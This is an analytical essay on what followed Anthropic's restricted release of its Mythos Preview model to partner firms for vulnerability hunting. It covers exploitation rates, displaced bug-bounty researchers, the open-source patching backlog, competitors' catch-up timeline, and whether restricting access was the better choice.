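Publishing a flaw tells attackers about it as well as users, so doubling the number of published flaws might have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of publication. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms. Mosk uses "zero-days" in the narrow sense of flaws that attackers were already using when they became public, and the share of these fell by about 70%.

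The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same: both before and after the launch, the partners disclosed about six or seven a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of flaws exploited can fall even if attackers exploit just as many, because the company is publishing more flaws. Suppose attackers exploit 5 of a company's 400 newly published flaws, or 1.25%. If the company then publishes 1,000 and attackers again exploit 5, the share drops to 0.5%.

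Mosk draws the same distinction and treats the fall in the share as suggestive. His evidence supports the narrower conclusion that attackers mostly left the additional flaws alone. Even that is uncertain because attackers exploit so few flaws. In the main comparison, they exploited 59 of the partners' flaws and 8 of the Chinese firms' within three months. His counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the partners' products, but not a moderate rise or fall.

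It is still reassuring, because the extra flaws gave attackers more to work with. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Attackers may already have had more usable flaws than they had time to exploit.

VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity has seen the same pattern across the industry. In an August interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), he discussed figures showing that CVEs had risen sharply in the first half of the year but exploited flaws had not. By November he had linked 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he offers this as evidence against Anthropic's warnings of danger.

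But one would also expect few attacks if the programme were working, since it aims to fix flaws before attackers know about them. Two exploited flaws in 442 isn't unusual anyway. In Mosk's data, attackers exploited about 0.9% of all flaws within two months, which would be about four in 442.

Any real drop in attacks would probably come later. Most of the exploits that attackers used between April and September predated the launch of Mythos Preview, so repairs in May could not have stopped them. There were also only about four attacks a month on undisclosed flaws in the partners' products, so even a large fall would be hard to see in six months.

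### Researchers who lost the race

Many large software makers pay outsiders who report flaws, but usually only the first to report each one. An independent researcher who specialised in Google's code was suddenly competing with Google employees who had Mythos.

Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on the partners' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than expected from other researchers' records. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other companies outside China, and they were no more likely to stop finding flaws altogether.

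The numbers behind these percentages are small. The 981 people who had done most of their work on the partners' code found about one fewer flaw per person every two years, or roughly 490 fewer a year in total. Mythos may not explain the whole drop, because these researchers' finds in the partners' code were already falling gradually during 2025. Mosk had no data on the researchers' earnings, so he can't say whether they lost money by moving to other code.

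If experienced people did move to searching software that the model had not reached, they spread some of the benefit. The partners still had enough outside help, because newcomers reported about four times as many flaws to them as before.

### The open-source backlog

Anthropic's figures for open-source software are much less encouraging. By 22 May it had reported an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. It had confirmed another 827 serious flaws but not yet reported them.

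Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. First, most of the reports were still well inside the 90-day window. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic was probably missing some patches. Third, Anthropic acknowledged that it was adding work to an already overloaded system, and said that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Its two-week average repair time is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes only flaws that have been repaired.

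By autumn the first reason no longer explained much. Maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws of all severities by 22 May, according to the dashboard text copied that week to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 patched out of 5,087. The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched reports had tripled to about 4,460. Between those dates, maintainers patched about 23 reported flaws a week while Anthropic reported about 150 new ones. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take nearly four years even if Anthropic reported nothing new, though some reports are wrong or too minor to need a fix.

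Garrity's count looks far worse. He uses Anthropic's public ledger, which marks some findings as fixed, rather than the dashboard's total for patches.

| | May–June | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| "Patched upstream" on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |

The June figure comes from Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026). In November, he concluded from the ledger that maintainers had fixed only 15 more flaws in two months, while Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the figure of 217. Poireault got no reply from Anthropic before publication.

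Fixing had not stalled that badly. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that the dashboard counts every reported flaw that has since been patched, and by that measure maintainers had fixed about 200 more since September. The figure of 629 may overstate Anthropic's contribution, though, because it includes patches from maintainers who never answered the report and might have found the flaw themselves.

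Garrity's comparison of 217 fixes with 37,966 findings is also unfair to the maintainers, because most of those findings had never reached them. Duplicates rose from 2 to about 1,670. Anthropic's glossary defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that matches another of the company's own findings, so the rise shows poor sorting at Anthropic. Garrity instead takes it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first.

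His broader complaint, that Anthropic was leaving volunteers to check its reports, has more support. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked reports, and in October Anthropic opened a scanner that projects can choose to use. Mythos had already produced unimpressive results in May on curl, a file-transfer program. By November, curl's maintainers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six were of low severity.

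Cornelißen reports that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves the maintainers time, but attackers can read about those flaws before there is a fix.

Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 reports had gone out by that route. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or already known. Anthropic says many others were real flaws it had lacked the capacity to report, so the software's maintainers could not start fixing them.

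### Why companies could fix faster

In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, a scanning product for businesses, customers used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because businesses were fixing their own code. A company can assign the repair to an employee, while an open-source maintainer may be a volunteer who has to verify a stranger's report before writing a patch. If Anthropic's explanation is right, a stronger model would not have helped the volunteers much.

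Part of the contrast comes from different counting methods. Mosk measured repair times only for flaws that vendors had already fixed and published, while the dashboard counts how many of all reported flaws have a patch. Microsoft might look slow by the dashboard's method, and a volunteer project might look quick by Mosk's. Outsiders cannot apply the dashboard's method to the partner companies, because the partners have not published how many of their findings they have fixed.

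Better reports can help volunteers. Cornelißen helps run a small AI scanning project that checks each finding and sends a reproducible demonstration with it. Maintainers had fixed about 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. It averaged eight reports per project, close to Anthropic's seven and a half, so the number of reports alone doesn't explain why a larger share got fixed. Cornelißen is describing his own work, and he may have chosen responsive projects.

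GitHub and Microsoft ran a similar pilot on a larger set of raw findings, cutting thousands down to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, according to *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026). That saves maintainers time, but someone else still has to check the findings.

### How long did the head start last?

In June, Anthropic forecast that many other AI companies would have models like Mythos in 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The first serious rival appeared well before December 2026.

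| Date in 2026 | What changed | Time since 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, with filters | 16 days |
| 9 June | Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with strict cyber filters | 9 weeks |
| 26 June | OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol to approved partners | 11 weeks |
| 6 October | Anthropic let security teams apply for its most capable models | 6 months |
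| Mid-November | OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra to the public, with filters | 7 months |

On 30 April the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview in its tests. Willison (2026) noted at the time that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was already generally available. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described the head start as "disappearing faster than expected". Harder tests later put Mythos Preview ahead at writing exploits, and that lead lasted longer, probably until GPT-5.6 Sol.

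The partners therefore had a head start of between two weeks and three months over other defenders, depending on the task. Some partners had a few more weeks because they had used the model before the launch. Defenders who were not on Anthropic's list had to wait until October for the company's own unrestricted model.

The lead over attackers lasted longer, because the public versions of these models had filters. Criminals who couldn't get past the filters needed a model they could download and run without them. In July the best downloadable model was still much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Based on the UK institute's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, a Chinese model as good as Mythos Preview would have arrived between August and November. But such a large jump may take longer to match, so attackers may still have been waiting in December.

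Anthropic's forecast could still prove right, since it was about many companies and OpenAI is only one. But even six to twelve months is short for the work involved. Jamie Dimon expected JPMorganChase to need a year for its repairs. A bank on that schedule, working at a steady pace, would be a little over halfway through after seven months, although it could fix the most dangerous flaws first.

Users also installed many of the partners' fixes after the partners had lost most of their lead over other defenders. Microsoft disclosed an average of 178 flaws a month in April and May and 592 a month from June to September, by which time Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 were both public. The timing is partly due to the normal delay between finding a flaw and publishing it.

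### The partners' gain and everyone else's

Mosk's results support the case for starting with a few large software makers, because the partners published far more serious flaws and fixed the ones they published as fast as before. The partners' customers include most of the organisations that Anthropic left out.

Those customers also got more work. Together, the 13 firms in the study went from disclosing about 380 flaws a month to about 1,500. Epoch AI (2026) found a similar surge across a group of notable organisations, whose high- and critical-severity CVEs reached about 2,500 in July, five times the monthly record before Mythos. One update can fix dozens of flaws, so the work rises less than fivefold. But a hospital that installs updates two months late now runs software with many more published flaws and more exploit code available for them.

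Mosk estimates that the partners removed about twice as many hidden flaws as Chinese and Russian firms that write their own products and were not on the list, relative to what each group had been doing before. Leaving flaws in Chinese products is also a risk for people outside China, because the ones attackers exploit are mostly in routers and cameras, which criminals take over in large numbers and can use to attack other people.

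None of this shows that restricting the model was better than the alternatives. Mosk compared firms that had Mythos with firms that did not. A gap would appear whether the restriction protected the firms without it or held them back. If Anthropic had given the model to every software maker on 7 April, the gap might have vanished and software might have been safer overall, or attackers might have obtained the model within days.

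The early release probably made software safer than giving Mythos Preview to nobody would have, because the partners fixed serious flaws and there is no sign that attacks on their products surged. It is harder to compare it with a release to a wider list of vetted defenders, like the thousands of people OpenAI was admitting in April. A wider release would probably have helped medium-sized software companies that had the staff to fix their own code, but it would have done much less for volunteer maintainers, who already had more reports than they could handle.
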